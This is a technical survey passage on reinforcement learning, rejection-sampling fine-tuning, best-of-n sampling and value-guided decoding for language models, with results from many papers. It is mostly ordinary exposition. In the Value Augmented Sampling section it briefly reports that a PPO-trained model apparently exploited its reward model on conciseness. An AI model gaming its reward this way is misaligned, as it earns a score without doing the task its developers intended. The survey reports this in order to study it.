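Two methods with the same target distribution can produce different models, because a real network can rarely match the target exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which each method measures KL divergence. Fine-tuning on filtered samples averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to one of them. Reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes wrong answers, but the policy can still give little probability to many of the right ones.

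Dymetman demonstrates the second problem in a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it can't use the first token when it generates the last. With beta at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three responses that repeat a single token. With beta at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered distribution would have given about half its probability to the six correct responses with a different middle token, which the trained policy rarely produced.

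Training with the KL divergence in the other direction kept much more variety, but the resulting policy was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model. Part of the collapse is explained by the policy's short memory, which is a limitation transformers don't share. But Dymetman also found collapse at small betas when the policy could represent the target perfectly, because the early push towards correct answers was so strong.

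If beta is zero, training no longer aims at one particular distribution, because a policy that always writes the same correct answer earns the same reward as one that varies among all the correct ones. Kruszewski and colleagues used GRPO with beta set to zero to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The trained model did much better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one problem they examined, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

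### Replacing base probabilities with values

Both the penalised optimum and filtering start from the base probabilities. Choosing tokens by value alone would cause no trouble if every value were exact and the reward captured everything people wanted, but in practice rewards leave out a great deal. A program that checks the final answer to an algebra problem gives no credit for grammar, so a misspelled word or a sudden switch into another language may not change the chance of success. Values alone don't exclude such tokens, but the base model's probabilities rule out most of them.

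According to *Q-SFT* (2024), standard Q-learning trains a network to predict values, so it keeps the pretrained model's internal representations but discards its learned token probabilities and some of the knowledge they contain.

Sampling in proportion to exp(Q/β), without the base probabilities, would be worse still. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 guarantees success and all the others guarantee failure. With β at 0.2, the good token is 148 times as likely as any other, but the model would choose it only 0.15% of the time because there are 99,999 others.

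Always choosing the token with the highest value avoids that problem but makes the choice depend on the value network's largest errors. If the errors are independent and typically about 0.1, the largest overestimate among 100,000 tokens will usually exceed 0.4. The errors are also likely to be largest for tokens that the base model almost never writes. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) explains that, in a network with a separate output for each token, rare tokens get so few updates that their values may be arbitrary. This is one reason the paper uses a network that predicts V instead.

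*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a related failure, in which a language model used as a value function misjudged moves it had not seen in training. The remedy was to consider only moves the policy was already likely to make. Errors early in a response can be especially damaging because they affect everything that follows, and Manvi and colleagues describe accurate values for early tokens as notoriously difficult to learn.

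Multiplying by the base probability limits how much an error in the value network can raise a token's probability. In the three-token example, the penalised optimum can't make any token more than 2.95 times as likely as before, even if the value network wrongly predicts certain success for it. A token with a base probability of one in a million would stay below three in a million. The limit is looser when the base model rarely succeeds, because V is then low. With a success rate of one in a thousand and the same beta, the same error could make a token about 129 times as likely.

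## Filtering samples and imitating the best, 2021 to 2024

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own best responses, needs no value network and hardly any new training code. It was preceded by best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and returns only the best one, without further training. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 2021 in which this method was competitive with RLHF. Best-of-n sampling adds the cost of extra samples every time someone uses the model, whereas fine-tuning needs them only during training.

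### The procedure

In each round, the policy generates K responses to each prompt, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Once the responses are scored, the developer keeps either the best one for each prompt or every one that passes a check.

The number of samples per prompt, K, matters most on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, four samples will include a correct solution about 4% of the time, and 96 samples about 62% of the time. A problem with no correct sample is left out of that round of training.

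Developers can also rank responses across all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, this drops one prompt and keeps two responses to another. The method also assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, although reward models usually learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Lambert suggests also training on randomly chosen samples as a control, to check whether selecting by score improves the results.

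### One round or many

In the one-round version, often called RFT, developers sample once and train once, usually starting from the base model. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, sampled 100 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, kept up to four different correct ones, and trained the original pretrained model on them. Training on these solutions helped as much as doubling the number of problems with solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

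A small model's solutions made better training data than those of much stronger models. Setlur and colleagues found that the base model gave the small model's solutions higher probability, and they argue that such text is easier to learn without memorising it. When each problem had only one solution, training on the small model's solutions still gave results more than one percentage point better.

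Other versions repeat the loop. STaR (2022) samples one response per problem. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR shows it the right answer and asks for the reasoning. Each round of training restarts from the pretrained model. RAFT instead keeps training the current model on the best of K responses to each prompt in a new batch. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) groups RAFT and a similar method, ReST, under the name expert iteration. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) traces expert iteration to a 2017 paper.

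### Llama 2

Lambert notes that developers have published little about how they choose prompts or fit rejection sampling into the rest of training. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It describes five successive versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, each using newer human preference data and better reward models. Up to version 4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again.

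Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its selected responses, so they were imitating a stronger model. At first, each version learned only from samples generated by the version before it. Version 3 got worse at writing rhyming poems, and the researchers fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

They also plotted the best and the median reward among up to 100 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, the median stayed flat while the best kept rising, and they interpret the gap as the potential gain from training on the best sample. This measure is optimistic because they used the same reward model to select the best sample and to measure the gain. Their helpfulness reward model matched human choices on only 63% of held-out comparisons from Meta's own data, though on 81% of those where people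 had marked one response as significantly better.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the PPO stage used a beta of 0.005 and ran for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total. By version 3, before any PPO, the chat model already scored higher than ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety under Meta's own reward models. Filtering can clearly improve a model a great deal, but the data and reward models were improving too, so the sequence of versions doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

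### How far the best of n is from the base model

Papers often give the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above can be derived by giving each possible response a rank u, the fraction of base-model responses that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. A response of rank u wins only if the other n − 1 samples all rank lower, so best-of-n sampling multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winners, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

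In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and that best-of-n beats a single base-model sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the reward used to select the best sample.

| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
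| 128 | 3.86 | 99% |

The formula can overestimate the divergence because it assumes every sample has its own rank, but a model can write the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most double the good response's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.86 nats at n = 128.

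Ties have the same effect, so with pass/fail rewards the divergence never exceeds that of keeping only correct responses. For long responses with graded scores, though, the formula is nearly exact. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most about 0.03 nats at n = 128.

These divergences are small compared with the 14 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' larger PPO policy, but repeated rounds drift much faster. If a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly and then goes through another round of best-of-4, the result is best-of-16. Five rounds give best-of-1,024, with a bound of 5.9 nats, from only 20 samples per prompt. A long loop therefore lacks the built-in limit on drift that a single round has. To reduce drift, Dong and colleagues offer the option of subtracting a KL penalty from each response's score before ranking.

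### How the training signal differs from PPO's

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that methods like RAFT can be seen as a form of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 or 0. REINFORCE multiplies every token's update by the response's reward, so responses with a reward of 1 are used for ordinary next-token training and those with a reward of 0 have no effect.

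PPO subtracts a value prediction from the reward before weighting each token. If the policy solves a problem half the time and lambda is 1, the first token gets a weight of about +0.5 in a correct response and −0.5 in a failed one. Filtering gives that token a weight of 1 in a correct response and 0 in a failed one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) lists the lack of signal from failures as one weakness of rejection sampling, since the model never learns directly what to avoid.

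Discarding failures doesn't by itself push training in the wrong direction. If the filter keeps every correct response and there is no KL penalty, the first update on fresh samples is the same on average as in reinforcement learning with a baseline, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The filtered update is noisier because it depends more on which correct responses were sampled.

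The agreement weakens as the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples. A filtering round draws all its samples before training starts, so later updates use text from an older version of the policy. PPO limits this problem by using ratios and clipping, and by soon collecting new rollouts. Touvron and colleagues describe the trade-off as breadth versus depth. Rejection sampling tries many responses to a prompt from one fixed policy, while PPO tries one response from a policy that keeps improving.

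Filtering also needs less memory than PPO. Dong and colleagues separate sampling, scoring and training, so they need to load only one model at a time, while PPO needs four. But filtering wastes samples. Patel gives the example of sampling 10 responses to each of 100,000 prompts, which means generating a million responses to train on 100,000.

### A mistake and its correction

Setlur and colleagues give an example of a correct response with a bad step. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice that, and the question is how much more she needs. The model correctly works out that she received $45, then writes that she needs 100 × 2 = $200. It next writes that she needs 100 / 2 = $50, and ends with the right answer, $5.

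The table adds invented values of V, the chance of success, to show how two training signals treat this response.

| Step | V before | V after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Filtering weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents gave $30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 1 |
| She received $45 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 1 |
| She needs $200 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| She needs $50 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 1 |
| She still needs $5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1 |

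Filtering trains the model equally to write the $200 step and the step that corrected it. The checker tests only the final answer of $5, so nothing in the data marks the $200 step as bad. With accurate per-token values, this one response would be enough to discourage the $200 step.

PPO with lambda at 1 would also encourage the mistake here, with a weight of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. But 70% of responses that make this mistake fail, and in those the mistake gets a weight of −0.8. The average weight is −0.5, the same as in the table. PPO can therefore learn that the step is bad without accurate values for later steps, but only if it trains on the failed responses too.

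Filtering reduces the mistake indirectly, because responses that contain it are less likely to be kept. Suppose the model makes the mistake 20% of the time at this point. Of those responses, 30% end correctly, compared with 80% of all responses, so the mistake appears in 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.8, or 7.5%, of the kept responses. A model trained on a large, representative set of correct responses would make the mistake less often than before.

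Small or deliberately varied training sets can lose this protection. If a developer keeps four different correct solutions and one contains the mistake, the mistake's share rises to 25%. Later training teaches the model that the $200 step is a normal part of solving the problem. On a harder problem, the model may write a similar step and fail to recover.

Setlur and colleagues tested this by inserting bad steps into correct solutions, choosing steps that usually led the model to fail. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the one that had generated them, and often produced more such steps. The test exaggerates the problem, since ordinary filtering would have removed many of these steps. But even without inserted mistakes, adding more self-generated solutions to a fixed set of problems stopped helping. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it eventually raised the error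 rate.

They then used wrong responses to find bad steps. For each one, they sampled continuations after every step, found the first step with the lowest estimated Q, and trained the model with DPO to prefer a correct solution over the response up to that step. This improved performance as much as using about eight times as many synthetic problems, compared with twice as many for RFT. Ordinary DPO, which contrasts whole correct and incorrect responses, did not improve on the supervised model, so the gain seems to depend on locating the error as well as having failures to learn from.

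### Direct comparisons

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and restarted training from the pretrained model each round. Starting with models already fine-tuned on worked solutions, expert iteration scored 48% and 53% on GSM8K, and the best PPO variants scored 46% and 51%. Without those worked solutions, PPO was one point ahead at both sizes. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% and 69%, and PPO scored 44% and 52%.

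With the fine-tuned starting models, PPO needed about 60,000 rollouts and expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many, but both took about a day because PPO's memory use slowed it down. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO is less useful when the result of adding a token is certain. They also found that neither method led the models to explore much beyond what they could already do. Given 96 attempts, most models of the same size could solve a similar range of problems.

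PPO's value network in these experiments had only four transformer layers of its own and otherwise shared the policy's layers. The results therefore show that filtering can match one lightweight version of PPO. They don't show how PPO would perform with a better value network.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) included GRPO in a later comparison, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, tuning each method separately. RAFT and GRPO used 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. The REINFORCE version used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline. The scores are average accuracy in percent across three benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

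| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ beat PPO on both models. Correcting for stale samples raised RAFT's score on Qwen by 3.8 points, leaving it 0.2 points behind GRPO, a gap too small to mean much. Clipping was essential, because RAFT with the probability ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

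RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed around iteration 100, when its policy had become much less varied, and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues argue that training only on successes concentrates probability on a few ways of solving a problem, so the model stops finding new ones. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the Llama model's policy more varied and improved its later training.

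Failed responses did not always help training, however. REINFORCE did worse than RAFT on Llama, and improved when the researchers removed prompts on which every response had failed. GRPO ignores such prompts because each response's reward equals the group average. Xiong and colleagues conclude that ignoring them accounts for most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE. One of their tests makes that less certain, because subtracting the group average from REINFORCE's rewards also cancels the effect of those prompts, yet it did not improve the training reward.

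All these comparisons used answers that a program could check. Havrilla and colleagues note that PPO did better than expert iteration in earlier studies with human preferences, and suggest that its KL penalty and clipping give some protection against an unreliable reward model. A single round of filtering also limits drift, but that may not be enough protection. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n sampling to the Reddit summarisation task, and the selected summaries beat the human-written ones only 32% of the time. After they retrained the reward model to give lower scores to the answers it rated highest unless the preference data supported them, the figure rose to 39%.

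## Adding values to a fixed model's probabilities, 2022 to 2025

PPO and filtering change a model's weights, but between 2022 and 2025 several groups kept the weights fixed and adjusted the model's choices during generation. Most of them added Q divided by beta to each token's log probability, as in the toy example. The right Q is hard to learn because most of the training text comes from people or models that had no value network, so it shows how responses turn out without one's guidance.

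### Learning from existing text

*Implicit language Q-learning* (ILQL) needs no new samples from a model. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, 2022) trained its value network on fixed collections of human text with a reward for every example.

They use film reviews to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose most sentences that begin "The movie was" are positive and most that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive sentences begin "The movie wasn't". A network that predicts the average outcome will favour "was". A system that can also steer the rest of the sentence should choose "wasn't" and then complete the sentence with one of the most positive endings.

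ILQL is designed to learn the value of finishing well through bootstrapping. The target for a token's Q is any reward that arrives with the token plus the network's own V for the next prefix. The target for V is an *expectile* of the Q-values, a kind of average that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. In the toy example, the three tokens had Q-values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Penalising both kinds of error equally gives the ordinary V of 0.55. Penalising underestimates nine times as heavily gives 0.73, and still heavier penalties move V towards 0.8, the value of the best token. Each V feeds into the Q of the token before it, so the value of a good ending propagates back to the start over many updates.

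The expectile uses only tokens that occur in the data, so it avoids many of the overestimates that come from taking the highest Q in the whole vocabulary. Snell and colleagues also apply a small next-token loss to the Q-values, which lowers the scores of tokens that people didn't write. During generation, ILQL adds (Q − V)/beta to the log probabilities of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same text. Subtracting V doesn't change the result, because V is the same for every candidate token.

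In one test, the model asked questions about a hidden picture and lost a point for each turn that left the picture unidentifiable. Ordinary fine-tuning on human dialogues scored −5.25, and no method did much better because the human questions were already good. The researchers then subtracted two points for every yes or no answer, which made the same dialogues poor examples. Fine-tuning now scored −10.85, fine-tuning on filtered dialogues −7.48, guidance by average outcomes −5.91 and ILQL −5.57.

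Most of the gain over filtering therefore came from using values at all, and bootstrapping added a little. Bootstrapping helped more under a stricter penalty that also covered replies such as "I can't tell". Under that penalty, guidance by average outcomes scored −7.63 and ILQL scored −6.57. The experiments had no PPO baseline. Training took about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning, and generation requires two networks.

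### Searching with PPO's value network

PPO produces a value network, which developers usually discard after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide the PPO-trained policy. The fixed model had therefore already been through reinforcement learning, and the value network had been trained on that model's rollouts.

Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, it runs a number of simulations through a tree of possible continuations. At each branch, a simulation follows the token with the highest

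Q + c × policy's probability × √(visits to the prefix) / (1 + visits after the token)

where c is a constant. The first term favours tokens that have led to high values, and the second favours likely tokens that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new prefix, the value network scores it, and the search averages that score into the Q-values along the path. After the last simulation, the system picks the next token according to how often the simulations visited each candidate. Values affect the choice through these visits and are not added directly to the log probabilities.

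When the task was to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, the PPO policy succeeded 52% of the time by itself and 87% with search. Training the policy with PPO for four times as many steps didn't close the gap. Best-of-50 sampling succeeded 51% of the time, but this was a weak version of the method because the best sample was selected using the value network instead of the usual reward model. On a chatbot task, search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75.

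Liu and colleagues also tried the chatbot task without search. They used the policy's probabilities only to shortlist the most likely tokens, then sampled from the shortlist using only the value network's scores. The average reward fell to 0.89. This is evidence against replacing probabilities with values, but the experiment doesn't test adding the two together.

Generating text with search takes roughly 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, where S is the number of simulations per token, although reusing parts of the tree saves some work. The sentiment experiments used 50 simulations per token, so generation could take nearly 100 times as long.

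### Values learned from the base model's samples

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues tried two ways of training a value network for a base model that had not been through PPO. The first, adapted from a 2021 method called FUDGE, samples responses from the base model and trains the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. The second, CD-Q, uses bootstrapping. Its target for a prefix is the average of the network's predictions after every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can be trained on text from any source, as long as the base model can supply those probabilities.

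Both versions estimate the ordinary V, so adding it to the log probabilities gives the ordinary-Q rule, not the penalised optimum for the whole response. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than RLHF's.

They also used the network to choose between blocks of text. The base model writes K candidate blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted value and repeats the process from there. This is best-of-n sampling applied several times within a response, so the bound on its KL divergence is the best-of-n bound multiplied by the number of blocks. With six candidates, the bound is 0.96 nats per block.

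When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among six candidate blocks did about as well as best-of-50, and both gave more reward than PPO for the same divergence. On helpful and harmless dialogue, adding values token by token gave little improvement over PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO. Choosing among blocks worked much better but still fell short of best-of-n.

The value network's inaccuracy probably explains part of that shortfall. On pairs of complete responses, the reward model matched the human choice 71% of the time and the CD-Q network 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Best-of-n uses the reward model directly, so it avoids the value network's additional errors.

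For the same K, the block method needs about as much computation as best-of-n, but a user can see the first block without waiting for K complete responses. A value network trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model also guided two larger ones without retraining, about as well as best-of-n. It also worked with a DPO-trained model, which needed eight candidates per block to match the base model without DPO using 32, at a total divergence of about 5 nats.

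*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* describes a similar, independently developed token-by-token method. The method trains a separate V network on base-model samples, using PPO's lambda setting to mix observed rewards with later predictions. At each step, the network scores the base model's most likely tokens, typically the top 20. All other tokens get the average of those scores, so the network can't promote an obscure token by mistake.

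GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the guided model's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model about 60% of the time, averaged over three qualities. PPO earned a higher reward for conciseness, yet GPT-4 still preferred the guided model's summaries on that quality, so PPO had probably exploited the reward model. On dialogue, the guided model beat DPO 55% of the time and roughly matched best-of-128. PPO remained unstable on dialogue after the researchers tried three codebases and more than 20 settings, so the result doesn't show what a well-tuned PPO run could achieve.

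The paper argues that PPO does worse because its value network has to follow a changing policy, whereas the guided method keeps the base model fixed. The results are consistent with that, but the guided model also uses far more computation per token. If the value network is as large as the base model and scores 20 tokens per step, generation takes about 21 times the base model's computation. That is roughly a sixth of what best-of-128 uses, in line with the reduction the paper reports. A smaller value network needs less computation but is less effective, though a 1-billion-parameter network guiding a 7-billion-parameter model still beat the unguided model 68% of the time.

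Guidance can also improve a model whose weights are private. OpenAI's interface returned GPT-3.5's five most likely next tokens, so guidance could add values to them. On a test of using a home-search tool, with one worked example in the prompt, this raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 63% to 85%.

### Retraining on guided text

A value network trained only on base-model text may be inaccurate on the text that guidance produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with iterative value refinement. The method trains a value network on four base-model responses per prompt, uses it to guide a new set of responses, and retrains it on those. A second round raised the average dialogue reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added only 0.05.

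The table gives each method's win rate against the base model on dialogue, judged by GPT-4, and the estimated computation for one training batch. The base model had 8 billion parameters and the value network 1 billion.

| Method | Win rate | Training computation (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 65% | 0.25 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 68% | 0.25 |
| IPO | 67% | 4 |
| DPO | 72% | 4 |
| Iterative value refinement | 78% | 2 |

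DPO beats Value Augmented Sampling here, the reverse of the earlier paper's result. The two papers used different models, and this DPO baseline learned from fresh base-model samples scored by the reward model, while the earlier one used a fixed set of preferences. The ranking of guidance and DPO evidently depends on such details. Liu and colleagues also note that guidance stays within the base model's most likely tokens, so it can't find good responses entirely unlike what the base model typically writes.

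### Q♯: learning the distribution of rewards

Q♯, from Zhou and colleagues, is designed to reach the penalised optimum itself. It uses the shortcut for text described earlier, training a network to predict the distribution of rewards that the base model's continuations would receive and then converting that distribution into Q with a formula.

With pass/fail rewards, the distribution comes down to one number, the chance of success s. The network learns it by classification, with the loss

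−r ln s − (1 − r) ln(1 − s)

where r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the network predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the response turns out to be correct and 1.61 when it is wrong. For graded rewards, the network can divide the range into bins and predict the probability of each.

Training data comes from a mixture of guided and base-model writing:

1. Choose a random point in the response.
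2. Let the guided model write up to that point.
3. Let the unguided base model write the rest, and score the result.
4. Label every prefix after the switch with that score, and add it to the data.
5. Retrain the network on all the data collected so far, and repeat.

The guided opening trains the network on the kinds of prefix that occur in use. The base model must write the ending because the shortcut is an average over base-model continuations. If the guided model finished the response, the labels would describe a policy that changes in every round. In the mathematics experiments, the first round used the base model alone, with 16 responses per question. The researchers stopped after two rounds because further rounds brought no major improvement.

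Training Q♯ requires no bootstrapping because every label is an observed reward. ILQL has to bootstrap because it estimates the value of a better continuation than the typical one in its data. Q♯ gets the value of better continuations from the formula, which gives extra weight to high rewards in the base model's distribution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) had already shown that final outcomes are enough for learning s with a squared-error loss like PPO's. The classification loss has the same minimum. In practice, most long prefixes appear only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

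Without bootstrapping, as with filtering, the network can't learn about a success that never appears in the samples. Q♯'s training also drops questions whose responses are all right or all wrong.

### Results on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, with beta set to 0.1. They compared Q♯ with guidance by ordinary Q-values, which they call Controlled Decoding. They tested both methods on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy is for a single response, in percent.

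| Model and test | Base | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding (nats) | KL, Q♯ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The two kinds of guidance differ little in accuracy. On GSM8K with Llama 3, the gap is about eight of the 1,319 test problems. They differ much more in divergence, which follows from their formulas. Suppose one token has an 80% chance of success and another 60%. With beta at 0.1, ordinary Q-values multiply the odds of the first over the second by 7.4, and penalised values multiply them by 1.33. Lowering beta to 0.05 raises the first factor to 55 but leaves the second at about 1.33. Zhou and colleagues found that the divergence under ordinary values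 rose steeply as beta fell, until accuracy dropped below that of the unguided model. Q♯ was much less sensitive to beta.

The value network was still far from exact. With a perfect network and beta at 0.1, guidance would have raised the success rate on a problem from the base model's 10% to more than 99.9%. The remaining failures must come mostly from errors in the network or from problems the base model almost never solves.

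The same value network was more useful for judging complete responses than for guiding them. When it picked the best of eight unguided Llama 3 responses, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.9%, compared with 78.4% for one guided response. A majority vote among the eight, with no value network, scored 85.8%. Guidance takes less computation than writing eight responses, but on these figures a developer who has enough for eight responses may not need it.

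The 1-billion-parameter network could also guide models with 70 billion parameters. On MATH, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B rose from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller network and 46.7% with the larger one, but its majority-voting score fell slightly. To save time, Q♯ scores only the base model's 20 most likely tokens, all in one extra pass through the small network. The mathematics experiments show that penalised values guide a model better than ordinary ones, but they did not include PPO or GRPO, so they do not show how guidance compares with training.

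### The star-graph task

Zhou and colleagues used an artificial task, finding paths in star graphs, to compare guidance with training. A star graph has several paths leading out from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step is hard, since each later step just follows the connections.

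Next-token training on correct paths teaches GPT-2 the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that path to its end. With five paths, this works a fifth of the time. Further training with REINFORCE or RPO, a variant of DPO, left accuracy at or below that level. DPO itself lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect paths, and accuracy fell to zero. Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy on new graphs.

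Controlled Decoding, which doesn't use penalised values, also solved the task, so the success came from having a separate network learn which first steps lead to the goal. DPO and RPO trained on pairs of correct and shortcut paths, and the value network trained on the same pairs, labelled 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn. The task shows that a value can be learnable even when several training methods fail to correct the policy, but its designers built it to expose this weakness, and the comparison did not include PPO.

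### A sure 0.1 against a small chance of 1

Ordinary and penalised values differ most in Zhou and colleagues' two-branch example, which has the same structure as the film reviews. Going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 only 5% of the time. Suppose the base model is equally likely to go either way, and beta is 0.1.

Under ordinary values, the left branch has a weight of exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.72, and the right branch has a weight of exp(0.05/0.1), or 1.65, so the guided model takes the left branch 62% of the time. Under penalised values, the right branch's weight is 0.05 × exp(1/0.1) + 0.95, or about 1,102, and the guided model takes the left branch only 0.2% of the time.

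Both kinds of guidance also apply to the next choice on the right, where each finds the reward of 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Over the whole path, the results are:

| | Base model | Ordinary values | Penalised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 50% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Average reward | 0.075 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| KL over the whole path (nats) | 0 | 1.16 | 3.66 |
| Reward minus 0.1 × KL | 0.075 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

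Reducing the KL penalty eventually makes ordinary guidance worse. With beta at 0.02, ordinary guidance goes left 92% of the time and its average reward drops to 0.17.

In the table, the optimal policy diverges much more from the base model than ordinary guidance does. Most of the difference is the ln 20, or 3.00 nats, for finding the good path, which Zhou and colleagues' calculation leaves out. The optimal policy still scores better on the penalised objective because its extra reward outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence.

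The example depends on graded rewards, so it also can't explain the results on mathematics. Q♯ has lower divergence on GSM8K and MATH because it makes smaller corrections at each token.

Retraining on guided text would also correct the error. After one round of iterative value refinement, the guided model would nearly always succeed on the right-hand branch, so that branch's new value would be 0.999 and the next round would choose it. Its penalised value is 0.70, because that value subtracts the penalty for departing from the base model to find the good path. Iterative refinement learns only the reward, so it would choose correctly here but could overrate other branches where success requires a large departure from the base model.

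### From guidance to trained weights

Good results from guidance don't show that training could build the same behaviour into the model's weights. A V network reads each candidate token before scoring it, so the system effectively looks one token ahead. A trained policy has to score the whole vocabulary at once, without reading any candidate first. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of their network that works this way, with one output per token. On validation problems, it scored 81.4% on GSM8K and 66.4% on MATH, compared with 82.3% and 67.4% for the version that reads each candidate. The drop in accuracy was small, but this network was still separate from the policy.

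Updating a model's weights for one prompt can also change its answers to others. Guidance leaves the weights fixed, so removing the value network restores the base model exactly. *Value Augmented Sampling* reports that its guided model kept more of its ability to answer medical questions than a DPO-trained model did.

Snell and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they used ILQL's already trained value network to train a policy. The method, *advantage-weighted regression*, is ordinary next-token training on the original data, with each token's loss multiplied by exp(advantage/beta). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained probabilities would equal those of the guided model, because common tokens appear more often in the data and tokens with higher advantages get larger weights.

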